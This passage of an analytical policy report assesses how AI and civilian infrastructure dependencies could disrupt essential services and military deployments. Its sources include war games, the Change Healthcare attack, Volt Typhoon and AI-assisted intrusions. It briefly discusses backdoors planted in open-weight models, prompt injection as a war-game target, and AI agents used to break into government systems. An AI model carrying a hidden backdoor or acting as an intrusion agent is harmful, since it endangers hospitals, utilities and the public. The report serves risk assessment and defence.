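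In the example of the 100 hospitals, suppose the shared supplier fails on only 0.1% of days, a tenth as often as the separate ones. The average number of hospitals without the service on a given day falls from one to 0.1, but about once every three years, all 100 lose it together. Which arrangement is better depends on what the hospitals do on that day. If the service writes notes that doctors can type themselves, the shared supplier is clearly better. But if it decides which emergency patients to treat first and nobody remembers how to do that without it, the harm from one such day could outweigh years of better service.

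Deliberate attacks make the comparison less favourable to the large supplier. Breaking into a company with 100 hospitals as customers is worth far more effort than breaking into a company with one, so the larger company needs much stronger security to be equally safe. AI suppliers still have security work to do. ARI cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND that identified 38 ways to steal an advanced model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

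Open-weight models are another way to depend less on the cloud. Their developers publish the weights, so a hospital or military unit can download a model and run it on its own computers. The model then keeps working when the cloud or an undersea cable fails, and the developer cannot switch it off. But the hospital or unit needs enough computing power and skilled staff, and has to protect the machines itself.

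Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish some of the best-known open-weight models, which raises the question of whether essential services in other countries should use them. Running a model on a properly isolated computer keeps patient records and grid data from reaching the developer, but a backdoor would still arrive with the download. The medical model with a planted false fact shows how hard such hidden behaviour might be to notice. The country a model comes from affects who might have a motive to plant something, but an outsider could also tamper with an American model.

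Local copies can also leave many services with a shared weakness. If a thousand hospitals download the same model, a data centre fire will no longer cut them all off from it, but the same malicious input may work against every copy. A cloud company can correct its model once for every customer, but hospitals with downloaded copies must each learn of the flaw and replace the model themselves, which will take some of them months.

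## How would losing civilian power, transport or care impede military operations?

A US Army unit usually needs a power company, a railway and a commercial port to reach a war overseas. The *Jack Voltaic 3.0 Executive Summary*, from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, notes that the Army neither owns nor operates most of the infrastructure it relies on. If these services failed, troops and equipment could arrive late, commanders might have to send soldiers to help civilians, patients could lose medical care, and the public might press the government to stay out of the war.

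The evidence is strongest for loss of care, because a 2024 cyberattack on a civilian company disrupted military pharmacies around the world. Late arrival of forces would probably matter more in a war, but the evidence for it comes from exercises and war games.

### From the base to the ship

*Jack Voltaic*, an article in *The Cyber Defense Review*, describes a hypothetical crisis in which the president orders two brigade combat teams, each with roughly 4,000 soldiers, to Europe at short notice. Attackers target civilian infrastructure in the United States and then NATO port cities, and fuel stops flowing normally. The table outlines such a deployment in general terms. Actual backups vary widely from place to place.

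| Stage | What is usually civilian | What can replace it, and for how long | What a delay does later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Electricity, often water | Generators and stored water, until fuel or water runs out | Loading starts late, and trains wait |
| Rail and road | Railways, hired trucks, traffic signals | Trucks can drive themselves to port, but tanks travel badly by road | Equipment misses its slot at the port |
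| Port | Cranes, power, cargo software | Vehicles can drive onto some ships, and another port may have room after some days | Ships leave late or partly loaded |
| Fuel | Pipelines and depots | Local stocks, until they run out | Generators and trucks stop |
| Communications | Telephone and internet networks | Military radios and satellites, though mobile phone masts often have only hours of battery power | The base, railway and port lose track of each other's plans |
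| Care for the wounded | Many of the hospitals at home | Military hospitals, until their beds are full | Field hospitals cannot send patients home |

How long a base's generator can run depends on fuel deliveries as well as the size of its tank. A generator with three days' fuel can run until something breaks if a tanker comes every second day, but it will stop after three days if the blackout has also shut down the pumps at the fuel depot. Islands have fewer alternatives. Bazilian and Matisek, in *The Grid is the Arsenal* (2026), warn that the grid in Guam, a Pacific island with important US bases, is falling critically short of power, which would be a problem for the bases even without an attack.

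Whether a delay matters depends on how much time the plan has to spare. Planners give a unit a Required Delivery Date, by which it must reach its destination. If the journey takes seven days and the unit has ten, it can still arrive on time after a three-day stoppage, but a five-day stoppage makes it two days late. If the railway and the port both close for the same three days, the delays overlap, because the train would have had to wait at the port anyway. An attacker causes a longer delay by closing the railway first and then the port just as the train arrives, but this requires good timing and access to both.

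Delays also continue after a port reopens. For example, if a port that normally works at 80% of capacity closes for three days, cargo worth 2.4 days of full-capacity work builds up. Once the port reopens, only a fifth of each day's capacity is free to clear that backlog, so the queue lasts another 12 days. Military cargo can jump the queue if staff can find it and get it past everything else in the yard.

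### Exercises in Charleston and Savannah

The Army Cyber Institute has studied these problems since 2016 through a series of exercises called Jack Voltaic. The first, held in New York with the bank Citi, examined how six sectors depend on each other. The second, held in Houston in 2018, combined a cyberattack with a hurricane. The institute held workshops in seven cities in 2019, and in September 2020 it ran Jack Voltaic 3.0, which tested whether attacks on Charleston and Savannah could delay forces leaving through their ports. One organiser told CyberScoop that officials chose the two cities partly because they are "two of the strategic ports that support force projection", which means sending forces abroad and keeping them supplied.

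Because of the pandemic, the organisers replaced a three-day event with one online day for each city. Port authorities, power companies, a trucking firm, AT&T, the Coast Guard, city emergency managers and an Army transport battalion took part. In each turn, they spent about 10 minutes reading messages about new problems, 15 discussing them within their own sector and 45 working out a response with everyone else. According to Smart Cities Connect, the problems included ransomware, a cargo ship accident, a flood and a failure of the 911 emergency number. The organisers began with small faults and hid the cause for as long as possible, to see when someone would recognise an attack and ask for help.

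The exercise found that a sophisticated adversary could make units miss their Required Delivery Date through attacks on commercial infrastructure and city services that were too mild to trigger an armed response. A summary in the Army Cyber Institute's slides adds that the attacker would not have to target military networks directly. The exercise also found no common standard for declaring a cyber incident. A fault that caused widespread delays but did not look catastrophic could therefore continue for some time before anyone started a joint response.

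The exercise is good evidence about how the organisations work together, since its participants came from the companies and agencies that would have to respond. It is much weaker evidence about how likely the delay is, because the planners controlled when the malware would spread from one sector to the next and assumed that the attackers had already broken in. They made that assumption because many of the city organisations lacked the resources to keep a capable attacker out. The summary also doesn't estimate the delay in days, so readers can't compare it with the slack in a real deployment plan.

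### A war game with an AI opponent

*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes a war game that CSIS ran on 21 July 2026 for members of two committees of the House of Representatives. The members, from both parties, played the US government. An AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played the Chinese government. It was trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

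Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* describes a game set in the summer of 2027, in which China holds a huge military exercise that in effect quarantines Taiwan. The players could not tell whether this was coercion, a blockade or preparation for an invasion. Meanwhile, hackers target the transport networks that US forces need. The scenario resembles what US officials fear from Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that they believe has been gaining hidden access to American infrastructure for use in a conflict.

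Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five, which CSIS calls the "emerging AI layer", were stolen credentials, misinformation, manipulated sensors, logistics optimisation and prompt injection. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

| Move | The US team | Red Kraken |
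|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread its defences across old and new targets | Concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days |
| 2 | Protected the main transport hubs | Attacked ports again, plus logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers, terminals and government |
| 3 | Kept defending a wide range of targets | Attacked undefended AI logistics software and the data it uses to forecast demand and route cargo |

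The third move of the CSIS game covered every step from an attack on AI to the army arriving late. Corrupting the data behind a cargo schedule can send ammunition to the wrong terminal even when all the cranes and trains are working. However, CSIS gives the length of the delay only for the port attack in the first move, which could just as well have been an ordinary cyberattack.

The rules also gave an attacker who moves second a large advantage. Suppose each side has 20 tokens, an invented number, and the defender puts two on each of the ten targets. An attacker who can see this needs five tokens to win a target, so it can win four of them with its own 20. Red Kraken did respond to the US team's choices, so its success in finding the gaps was due partly to the agent's ability but also in large part to the rules. A real attacker would often have to guess where the defences were.

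The figure of three to five days comes from one run of one game, not from measurements at a real port, and the designers decided that half of the targets would belong to the AI layer. A game like this can expose a dependency that its players had overlooked. Here the players guarded the transport hubs and left commercial services exposed, which seems like a mistake that real officials could make too. CSIS recommends mapping the software, cloud providers and AI systems that support mobilisation, which would be sensible even if the game's estimate of the disruption's length were quite wrong.

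Some conclusions went further than the game could support. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), Representative Michael McCaul called for "a decisive American lead in the AI race". The game did not compare a United States that led in AI with one that trailed. It also didn't test whether the crisis would happen, and Defense One reported that US intelligence agencies had judged earlier in the year that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027.

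### Units that carry their own power

Combat units bring generators, fuel and radios because they expect to fight in places without a working grid. A blackout in Georgia would have little effect on a brigade already in the field. Forces can also take another route when one is disrupted. In the first move of the CSIS game, rail and aviation kept running while the ports had problems.

This reply is strong for units that have already arrived and for light units that can fly, but weaker for heavy units. An armoured brigade has more than 80 tanks, and a C-17 transport aircraft carries one at a time, so aircraft can't really replace a ship. A second port helps if the attacker has closed only the first, but it helps less if the attack is on cargo software that both ports use, or if every commercial shipper is also rerouting there.

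The reply also applies only to the first weeks. A brigade that reaches the front with its own generators still needs fuel, spare parts and ammunition from home. Bazilian and Matisek point out that factories for precision munitions need a great deal of electricity and take years to build, so a country can't quickly replace them in a crisis. A short outage would probably have little effect on such a factory. A long power shortage could limit how many missiles arrive months later, but that is more a problem of grid capacity than of hacking.

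Delays in military movement would therefore plausibly impede operations mainly when a few days matter, as they might if China acted quickly against Taiwan. In a slower build-up, planners would have time to absorb a stoppage of three to five days.

### Soldiers sent to help at home

If an attack left a city without power or water, its officials might ask for soldiers to direct traffic, deliver supplies or repair equipment. In the United States, many of those soldiers would come from the National Guard, whose part-time members can also deploy overseas. A Guard transport company delivering water to a suburb would be unavailable to move tanks to a port that day.

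The Georgia and South Carolina National Guards took part in Jack Voltaic 3.0, which examined how cities would ask the military for help with a cyberattack. A policy for such help existed, but the Army Cyber Institute found that nobody had exercised it, and it was unclear how it would work in an incident. The institute suggested giving cities a priced list of available help, as the military already does for physical equipment. It also wanted to explore the reverse, in which a base asks the surrounding community for support.

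The exercise does not show how many troops an attack would divert, or whether a commander would release soldiers who were about to deploy. During a war, the Pentagon could refuse many of the requests for troops. Competition for cybersecurity specialists seems more likely to cause trouble, since there are fewer specialists than troops, and the base, the port and the city would all need them at the same time.

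### Where the wounded would go

The US military has its own hospitals, but a large war could fill them. If that happens, the government plans to use the National Disaster Medical System, which it set up in 1984 partly to move wounded troops to hospitals around the country. More than 1,800 civilian hospitals participate voluntarily. The government has used the system in disasters but has never activated it for combat casualties.

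The National Center for Disaster Medicine and Public Health is an interagency organisation that prepares military and civilian health care for a war with what its interview with Statecraft calls "a peer or a near-peer". It plans for 1,000 casualties a day for 100 days. The Center's *Military-Civilian National Disaster Medical System (NDMS) Interoperability Study* says it "remains unclear" whether the system could handle this. A pilot programme launched in 2020 is trying to strengthen links between military and civilian hospitals in five metropolitan areas.

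Wounded soldiers would be hard to accommodate because they would not be spread evenly across hospitals. They need trauma surgeons, burn units and blood, and they will go where aircraft can land and those specialists work. If each patient stays for ten days, an assumption for illustration, the wounded occupy 10,000 beds at any time. That is fewer than six beds each across 1,800 hospitals, but if five metropolitan areas took all the patients, each area would need 2,000 beds. American hospitals were about three-quarters full on average between late 2022 and early 2024, and their empty beds are of little use without nurses to staff them.

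Hospitals also need somewhere to send patients who are recovering. *The Need to Incorporate Post-Acute Care Entities* notes that the system's patient care guidelines cover hospitals but not rehabilitation and nursing facilities. If waiting for a place in one of these facilities kept patients in the hospital for 15 days instead of 10, the same 1,000 casualties a day would occupy 15,000 beds.

Hospitals treat fewer patients during a ransomware attack, so a cyberattack could have much the same effect as losing beds. If it hit hospitals receiving the wounded, coordinators could divert some of the patients to other cities, unless the attack had hit a supplier that the hospitals there also use. Operations would suffer once field hospitals overseas could no longer send patients home and had no room for new ones. That would take both a successful attack and a large war with many casualties. The military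 does depend on civilian hospitals, but it can run out of medical capacity without an attack, so the attacker's contribution is hard to estimate.

### The attack on Change Healthcare

The best evidence of damage to a military service comes from an ordinary criminal attack in 2024 on Change Healthcare. The company passes prescriptions, insurance claims and payments between pharmacies, doctors, hospitals and insurers. According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey*, it handles 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in every three patient records.

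On 12 February, criminals used compromised login details to enter Change's network through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They moved through the systems, copied data and, nine days later, launched ransomware. The parent company, UnitedHealth Group, did not yet know how they had got in, so it immediately disconnected Change's data centres from the outside. Witty (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive, told the Senate in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* that this was "extremely disruptive" but had kept the malware from spreading to other companies. The disconnection cut off customers whose own computers were not infected.

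Witty decided to pay the ransom. SC Media's *Change Healthcare incident caused by compromised Citrix credentials* gives the reported sum as $22 million. The company's staff and outside specialists still had to replace thousands of laptops and rebuild the data centre network, and the company sent some of its work to competitors. By late April, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to health care providers in early payments and interest-free loans. The breach affected the data of about 192.7 million people, according to the final count in PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*.

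The American Hospital Association (2024) invited every US hospital to answer a survey on 9–12 March. Of the roughly 1,000 that did, 74% reported effects on direct patient care and 94% reported a financial impact. Hospitals with the worst problems may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower.

Military pharmacies used the same commercial system, and the Defense Health Agency's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Impact on MHS Pharmacy Operations* (2024) reports that the shutdown affected all of them worldwide. Staff switched to manual procedures and filled urgent prescriptions first. Their speed depended on each clinic's staffing and resources. The military's home delivery service continued to fill prescriptions.

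Witty testified that 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change before the attack could process claims again by 7 March. The Defense Health Agency's *Full Military Pharmacy Operations Restored After Change Healthcare Cyberattack* (2024) did not appear until 25 April, 64 days after the shutdown. Some of the gap may be a delay in announcing the restoration, but the military may also have checked the new connections more slowly than a high-street pharmacy would.

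The attack shows how a civilian supplier's failure can impede the armed forces. It slowed a military service on several continents, although nothing suggests that the criminals were targeting the military. Because the attack did not involve AI, it is not evidence of how easily an AI system could be compromised. However, an AI company that served as many pharmacies and had no substitute ready could presumably cause a similar disruption by going offline.

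The military consequences seem to have been mild. In its statements, the agency described slower prescriptions but did not mention any late deployment or cancelled mission. Its 9.5 million beneficiaries include retirees and families, so many of the people waiting for medicine would not have deployed anyway. The same outage would have been more serious if two brigades had been collecting several months' worth of medicine before leaving. Even then, pharmacists could have served the brigades first, though everyone else would have waited longer.

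### Pressure not to fight

In the CSIS scenario, China wanted to put political pressure on the US administration as well as delay US forces. An attacker might hope that people without electricity or medicine would ask why their government was joining a distant war. The government might also hesitate because it could not tell whether the failures were an accident, a warning or the start of an attack. CSIS argues that even a short port disruption can distract leaders when they have to decide whether to mobilise.

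Taiwan's government could face this pressure more directly. In *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October on another exercise, whose organisers concluded that Washington needs to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without starting open military conflict. Taiwan might then give way before the United States had decided to send ships, so China might not need to delay them. Taiwan's own Han Kuang exercises have simulated cyberattacks as well as strikes and a blockade, according to The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A*.

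Political pressure has the weakest evidence of the four effects. Politicians and experts in a tabletop exercise can say what they would do, but neither they nor their voters have spent a week without water. It is also unclear whether the pressure would hinder military operations or increase support for them. A closed port delays tanks regardless of public opinion, but people who blame a foreign government for a blackout may want their own government either to back down or to retaliate.

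## What have real attacks on essential services shown so far?

No publicly known attack has compromised an AI system, caused an essential service to fail as a result, and thereby delayed a military task. Attackers have done each of these separately, in largely unrelated cases.

| Part of the chain | Clearest cases | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone compromises an AI system | The altered Amazon coding assistant, 2025 | The malicious instructions failed to run, so no service failed |
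| An essential service fails or becomes unsafe | Blackouts in Ukraine, 2015 and 2016; intrusions at US water utilities, 2026 | The attackers targeted ordinary computers and controllers, and nobody has documented a military effect |
| A military task suffers | Change Healthcare, 2024 | The attackers used ordinary ransomware, and the known military effect was slower prescriptions |

Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres come closest to the full sequence, in which an attack on AI disrupts essential services and that disruption affects military operations. The data centres can run AI, and many services failed when they were hit, but again nobody has documented a military effect.

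### Hidden access to American utilities

US officials worry most about an attack that hasn't happened yet. Attackers prepare for one by pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping hidden access to a network so they can disrupt it later. The group best known for this is Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state-backed group behind the scenario in the CSIS war game. *Patrick Miller Testimony* (2025), which a grid security consultant gave to a US commission on China, dates the group's activity to at least 2021. Its members prefer to use the administrative tools already on a victim's computers rather than their own malware. Security engineers call this "living off the land", and it makes an intruder look much like an employee doing routine maintenance.

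In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI published *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. The agencies had found the state-sponsored group in the IT networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some in Guam. The intruders had kept their access to some of these networks for at least five years.

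The agencies inferred the purpose from the intruders' targets and behaviour, which did not look like ordinary spying. A small water company has few secrets worth years of work, but a military base may depend on its water. According to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, investigators found traces of the group near several US military bases. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, told Congress in April 2026 that such access would let China "disrupt military logistics, delay deployments" and exploit other dependencies (*Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*).

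This is a reasonable inference, but nobody has published an order or a plan that would confirm it, and China denies any involvement. A state can also use hidden access to collect information, to threaten an opponent without acting, or to attack. In RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, Louise Marie Hurel judges that the United States almost certainly had access to Venezuelan networks before its raid there in January 2026. If a Venezuelan engineer had found the intruders in 2025, their presence alone would not have shown whether they meant to switch anything off.

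In early 2026, two years after the agencies' warning, Dragos, a company that investigates intrusions into operational technology, reported that Volt Typhoon had kept attacking US utilities throughout 2025. A second group, which Dragos calls SYLVANITE, breaks in and then hands the access to Volt Typhoon. Dragos also found that, besides copying files from office networks, Volt Typhoon was now interacting with devices connected to the control networks and stealing sensor and operational data. An intruder who knows only the office network can lock the billing system, but needs to know how the plant operates to cause a particular failure there.

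Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, said there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". Lee thinks several of the largest electricity companies can detect and remove Volt Typhoon, but most water utilities will never be able to. Dragos sells this kind of detection, so Lee has a commercial reason to be pessimistic. But government officials describe the problem similarly. Sutton told Congress that the Chinese groups persist even after discovery. The total number of victims is unknown, and nobody has publicly reported a service that Volt Typhoon shut down.

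### Power cuts alongside military action

Russia and the United States have both cut an opponent's electricity during a conflict, though the United States may not have done it by hacking.

| Attack | How long the power was off | Who lost it | Documented military benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian distribution companies, December 2015 | One to six hours | About 225,000 customers | None |
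| Kyiv, December 2016 | About an hour | Part of the city | None |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Not published | Not published | Coincided with missile strikes, but nobody has measured the benefit |
| Caracas, January 2026 | Minutes to three days, depending on the district and the account | Disputed | Nobody has separated it from the rest of the raid |

In 2015 the attackers took over operators' computers and opened circuit breakers remotely. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, so power returned the same day. The malware used in 2016 could send commands directly to the equipment, but that blackout was shorter. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. Russian-backed forces were already fighting in eastern Ukraine, but both blackouts were far from the front and look more like intimidation or practice than support for troops.

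The 2022 attack had a clearer connection to the fighting. Hurel describes how Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, coordinated power disruptions with missile strikes and then deployed malware that erases data. This coordination also makes the cyberattack's effect hard to judge. If missiles and hackers hit the same grid in the same week, a commander who benefits from the blackout can't tell which caused it.

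The blackout in Caracas raises the same difficulty. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while parts of the city were dark. President Trump said the lights were off "due to a certain expertise" the United States had, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed Cyber Command among the organisations contributing to the operation. Many journalists concluded that hackers had caused the blackout. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) attributed it to manipulated control systems and ruled out bombed towers or severed lines.

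However, the attackers certainly damaged the grid physically. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos of at least three damaged substations, with large bullet holes, destroyed equipment and, at one, fires still burning. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian harm in wars, cites the state power company's statement that the attack "severely damaged" two substations and put four lines out of service. Grid specialists who watched the videos told CyberScoop that this damage alone could explain the outages. Patrick Miller, who gave the 2025 testimony on Volt Typhoon, questioned why a cyberattack would have been needed.

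Accounts differ on how long the blackout lasted. *Why I'm withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (Goodin, 2026) reports that, according to unnamed officials who spoke to *The New York Times*, most residents of Caracas lost power for only a few minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was captured lost it for three days. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer with a team in the country, told CyberScoop that very few areas lost power and that those outages lasted from a few minutes to a couple of hours. An outage of a few minutes is about what one would expect if hackers opened breakers that operators could close again, while hours or days suggest broken equipment. Both may have happened in different districts.

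General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, later gave some official confirmation when he praised its staff for integrating "cyber effects and intelligence" into the Venezuelan mission (*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026). This rules out that the hackers only gathered information. Rudd did not say what they disrupted, and it could have been radar or communications rather than the grid.

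The blackout may have helped the raid. Earl Shockley, a former grid operations engineer, suggested to CyberScoop that a short outage caused by a cyberattack could have blinded the defenders, and that physical damage could then have slowed the grid's recovery. Sutton called Venezuela the best example of how the US military combines different effects, and stressed that no Americans died. Hurel is more sceptical, because the mission depended on disabling the air defences, which US forces could do by jamming or bombing with or without a blackout.

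Venezuela's grid was also an unusually easy target. One dam supplies 70–80% of the country's electricity, and poor maintenance had caused large blackouts for years. An attack that worked there might fail against a well-maintained grid with several sources of power. But hackers have trouble limiting the damage to a neglected grid, since one deliberate fault can set off others they didn't plan.

### Water utilities and a British power plant

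In the summer of 2026, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the hackers changed the water pressure in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

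At about the same time, hackers with links to Iran forced a British power plant to close for four days, as Townsend (2026) reported in *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days*. The shutdown lasted longer than the disruption in any of the Ukrainian cities, but customers noticed nothing because other plants replaced its output. The public still doesn't know what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached.

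The Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS reported in mid-August that there was no evidence of AI in the water attacks, although they came in the same month as official warnings about AI-written hacking tools (*自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报*, 2026). Most of the victims were small systems whose controllers were reachable from the internet with a default or weak password, so an attacker would hardly need AI to get in.

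### AI as the attacker's tool

Three developments in 2026 involve AI, but as a tool for attackers rather than a target, so the checks that protect a forecasting model or a medical assistant would have made no difference.

On 19 August, the NSA and four other US agencies published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). PLCs, or programmable logic controllers, are small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and production lines. Unidentified attackers were using AI to write scripts that exploit these controllers while posing as ordinary monitoring software. Energy, water, chemicals and food were among the most targeted sectors. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring sites and refining their methods to prepare for later disruption, but reported no outages. The targeted models include safety controllers, so plants' safety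 systems may also be at risk.

The weaknesses were old, but AI had reduced the work needed to exploit them. *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs* quotes Siemens as telling Smart Industry that the warning "does not describe new vulnerabilities". Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain such a device or study its technical manuals before they could target it. AI models have already been trained on much of that material.

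In early July, attackers used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. The Israeli security company Dream later found the attackers' working files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that in about four days, up to eight agents working in parallel mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

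The attack in Taiwan was less than fully autonomous. Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents, and Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" and said the system had needed a lot of careful adjustment. It is also not clear that the agents broke into any energy company's systems. CBINEWS lists at least seven energy companies among the victims, but in the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, Dream said only that the agents had scanned them for weaknesses.

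The agents in Taiwan overcame a problem that had held back an earlier attack. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) that its model sometimes invented results, so the attackers had to check everything. The company considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The system in Taiwan rechecked its own findings and discarded seven false ones.

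In October, the security company Frenos published tests of ten unnamed AI models, which Sabin (2026) describes in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. Each model received information about an industrial target and had to plan the steps of an attack. In 2,520 attempts to build a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded 17.9–31.9% of the time. Among open-weight models, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

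Even a rate of 36.2% may be useful to an attacker. If attempts were independent, three would produce at least one working plan 74% of the time (1 − 0.638³). But someone with no expertise could not tell which plans would work without trying them, and a failed attempt can alert the operator or disrupt the equipment. The models also started with information that a real attacker has to gather, and they never had to carry out their plans. However, Frenos guided them with fairly simple software, and better tools would probably raise the scores. Frenos's business is testing the security of industrial systems, so it benefits if customers find the results alarming.

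These cases suggest that AI widens the group of people who can attack industrial equipment. A small group that knew nothing about controllers two years ago can now get a working script to attack a badly protected one. Most of the new danger therefore falls on the small utilities that leave such devices exposed. This is also the part of the danger that owners can do most to reduce. The experts in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, hold roughly this view and think established security measures can largely control the risk.

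An attacker who gains access to a device is still far from able to stop an army. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that an agent can map 21 systems in four days but can't identify which of them matter to the organisation. An attacker who wants to delay a brigade has to know which substation powers the rail yard and when the brigade's train leaves.

### Are such attacks worth much in a war?

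Some officials and security companies see a growing danger in attackers combining access prepared in advance with tools that almost anyone can use. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the exploration of Siemens controllers was "the first half of an effects operation", and that the second half takes little effort once the first is done.

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that cyberattacks usually disappoint the states that order them. An attacker who works secretly through someone else's system wants speed, strong effects and control, but gaining more of one tends to mean losing some of the others. Hurrying leaves less time to learn how the system behaves, so the attack may fail or spread further than intended. Greater damage takes longer to prepare, which gives defenders more time to notice. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think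 tank, studied Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and concluded that cyberattacks had added little to the effects of missiles and artillery.

Hurel's reading of Caracas supports Maschmeyer and Bateman. She writes that in a military operation that has already begun, bombing offers certainty that "cyber effects struggle to match". Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, told CyberScoop that the planners probably took months to prepare the cyber targets and days to prepare the physical ones. He also noted that a cyberattack is reversible. Commanders keep using cyberattacks, however, and Caine again named Cyber Command among the "first movers" in the campaign against Iran, according to Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026). This shows that commanders find hackers useful as support for an attack with aircraft and missiles, which is consistent with both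 Maschmeyer's and Bateman's arguments.

The 2026 evidence weakens the argument about speed. Four days is very fast for an intrusion into 21 connected systems, even if stealing records is easier than disrupting a power station. A state can also gain access years before a crisis, as Volt Typhoon seems to be doing, so that the months of preparation don't delay the attack. It can lose that access when a utility replaces equipment or changes passwords, so it has to keep renewing it, but cheap AI labour should make that easier too.

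It affects the argument about damage much less. The water attacks led to precautionary warnings, and the British plant's closure had no effect on the country's supply. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare still caused the most serious known disruption of a military service.

There is little sign of better control either. The agents in Taiwan went on from their main targets to suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and the energy companies. This shows impressive reach if the operators planned it, but unplanned spread can get a secret operation discovered. A state that had spent five years hiding in a water company's network would not want an agent to take that risk.

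Whether the attacker could use missiles instead may matter more than any of this. In Ukraine and Venezuela the attacker was already using force, so missiles were a real alternative to hacking. In the early days of a crisis over Taiwan, China could not bomb a port in California unless it was ready to start a war with the United States. A cyberattack that slowed the port for three days would be worse than a missile in almost every military respect, but it might be the only option China was willing to use. Bateman's finding about Ukraine tells us little about that situation.

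For this kind of attack, the information Volt Typhoon has collected is probably more useful than AI-written scripts. Dragos found that the intruders had obtained maps and other geographic data that utilities use to run their networks, which could help them plan precise attacks on electricity and water. A criminal group with a good AI model can find an exposed pump controller somewhere in the country, but a state with those maps may already know which pumps supply a base, and AI could help it with the rest of the attack.

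## How are these dependencies assessed?

The US military uses a process called mission assurance to try to identify and protect the things its missions cannot do without, such as pumps and substations, before an opponent can exploit that reliance. Civilian agencies assess the risks of AI separately, one sector at a time. No public assessment of either kind estimates how likely an attack on AI is to delay a military task.

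### From a mission to its suppliers

The Department of Defense's *Mission Assurance Construct* (2018), amended in 2022, starts from a mission such as a war plan. The responsible command lists the tasks in the plan and the capabilities each task requires, along with how much of each capability is needed, where and when. The organisations that supply the forces then identify the assets each capability depends on. An asset can be a person, a building, a machine, a computer program or information such as live weather data, so an AI model could qualify.

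An asset counts as critical if losing it would seriously damage the capability and at least one of these is true:

- Nothing else can do the job.
- Several assets must all work together. If moving the cargo takes four locomotives, losing one is enough to fail.
- A substitute exists, but another part of the same mission needs it.
- A substitute exists, but nobody has tested it.

The last rule is useful for assessing dependence on AI. Under this rule, a port's cargo-scheduling software stays critical until staff have shown that they can schedule cargo by hand, even if managers believe they could.

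Commands then rank the critical assets by the consequence of losing them. An asset is Tier 1 if its loss would make a strategic mission fail, and Tier 2 if its loss would badly weaken one. A shorter list, which the secretary approves, covers assets whose loss could cripple several missions.

Next, assessors rate the threat and look for vulnerabilities. For the most capable foreign opponents, they follow fixed rules instead of estimating the probability of an attack. They rate the threat "high" if intelligence shows that such an opponent is actively targeting the asset or the infrastructure that supports it. They rate it "significant" if the opponent knows that the asset matters or has a history of attacking similar targets. Volt Typhoon's intrusions would presumably justify a "high" rating for some bases' power and water.

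For the most important assets, a team from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency visits the site, looks for single points of failure and monitors network traffic. The monitoring is probably the best way to discover software that calls an outside AI service, but the owner can request a waiver from it. The assessors combine consequence, threat and vulnerability to rate the chance, from low to high, that the asset will fail the mission. Commanders can fix the weakness, prepare a workaround or accept the risk. However, no funding is directly tied to the programme, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Mission Assurance* (2026).

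### Where AI can be missed

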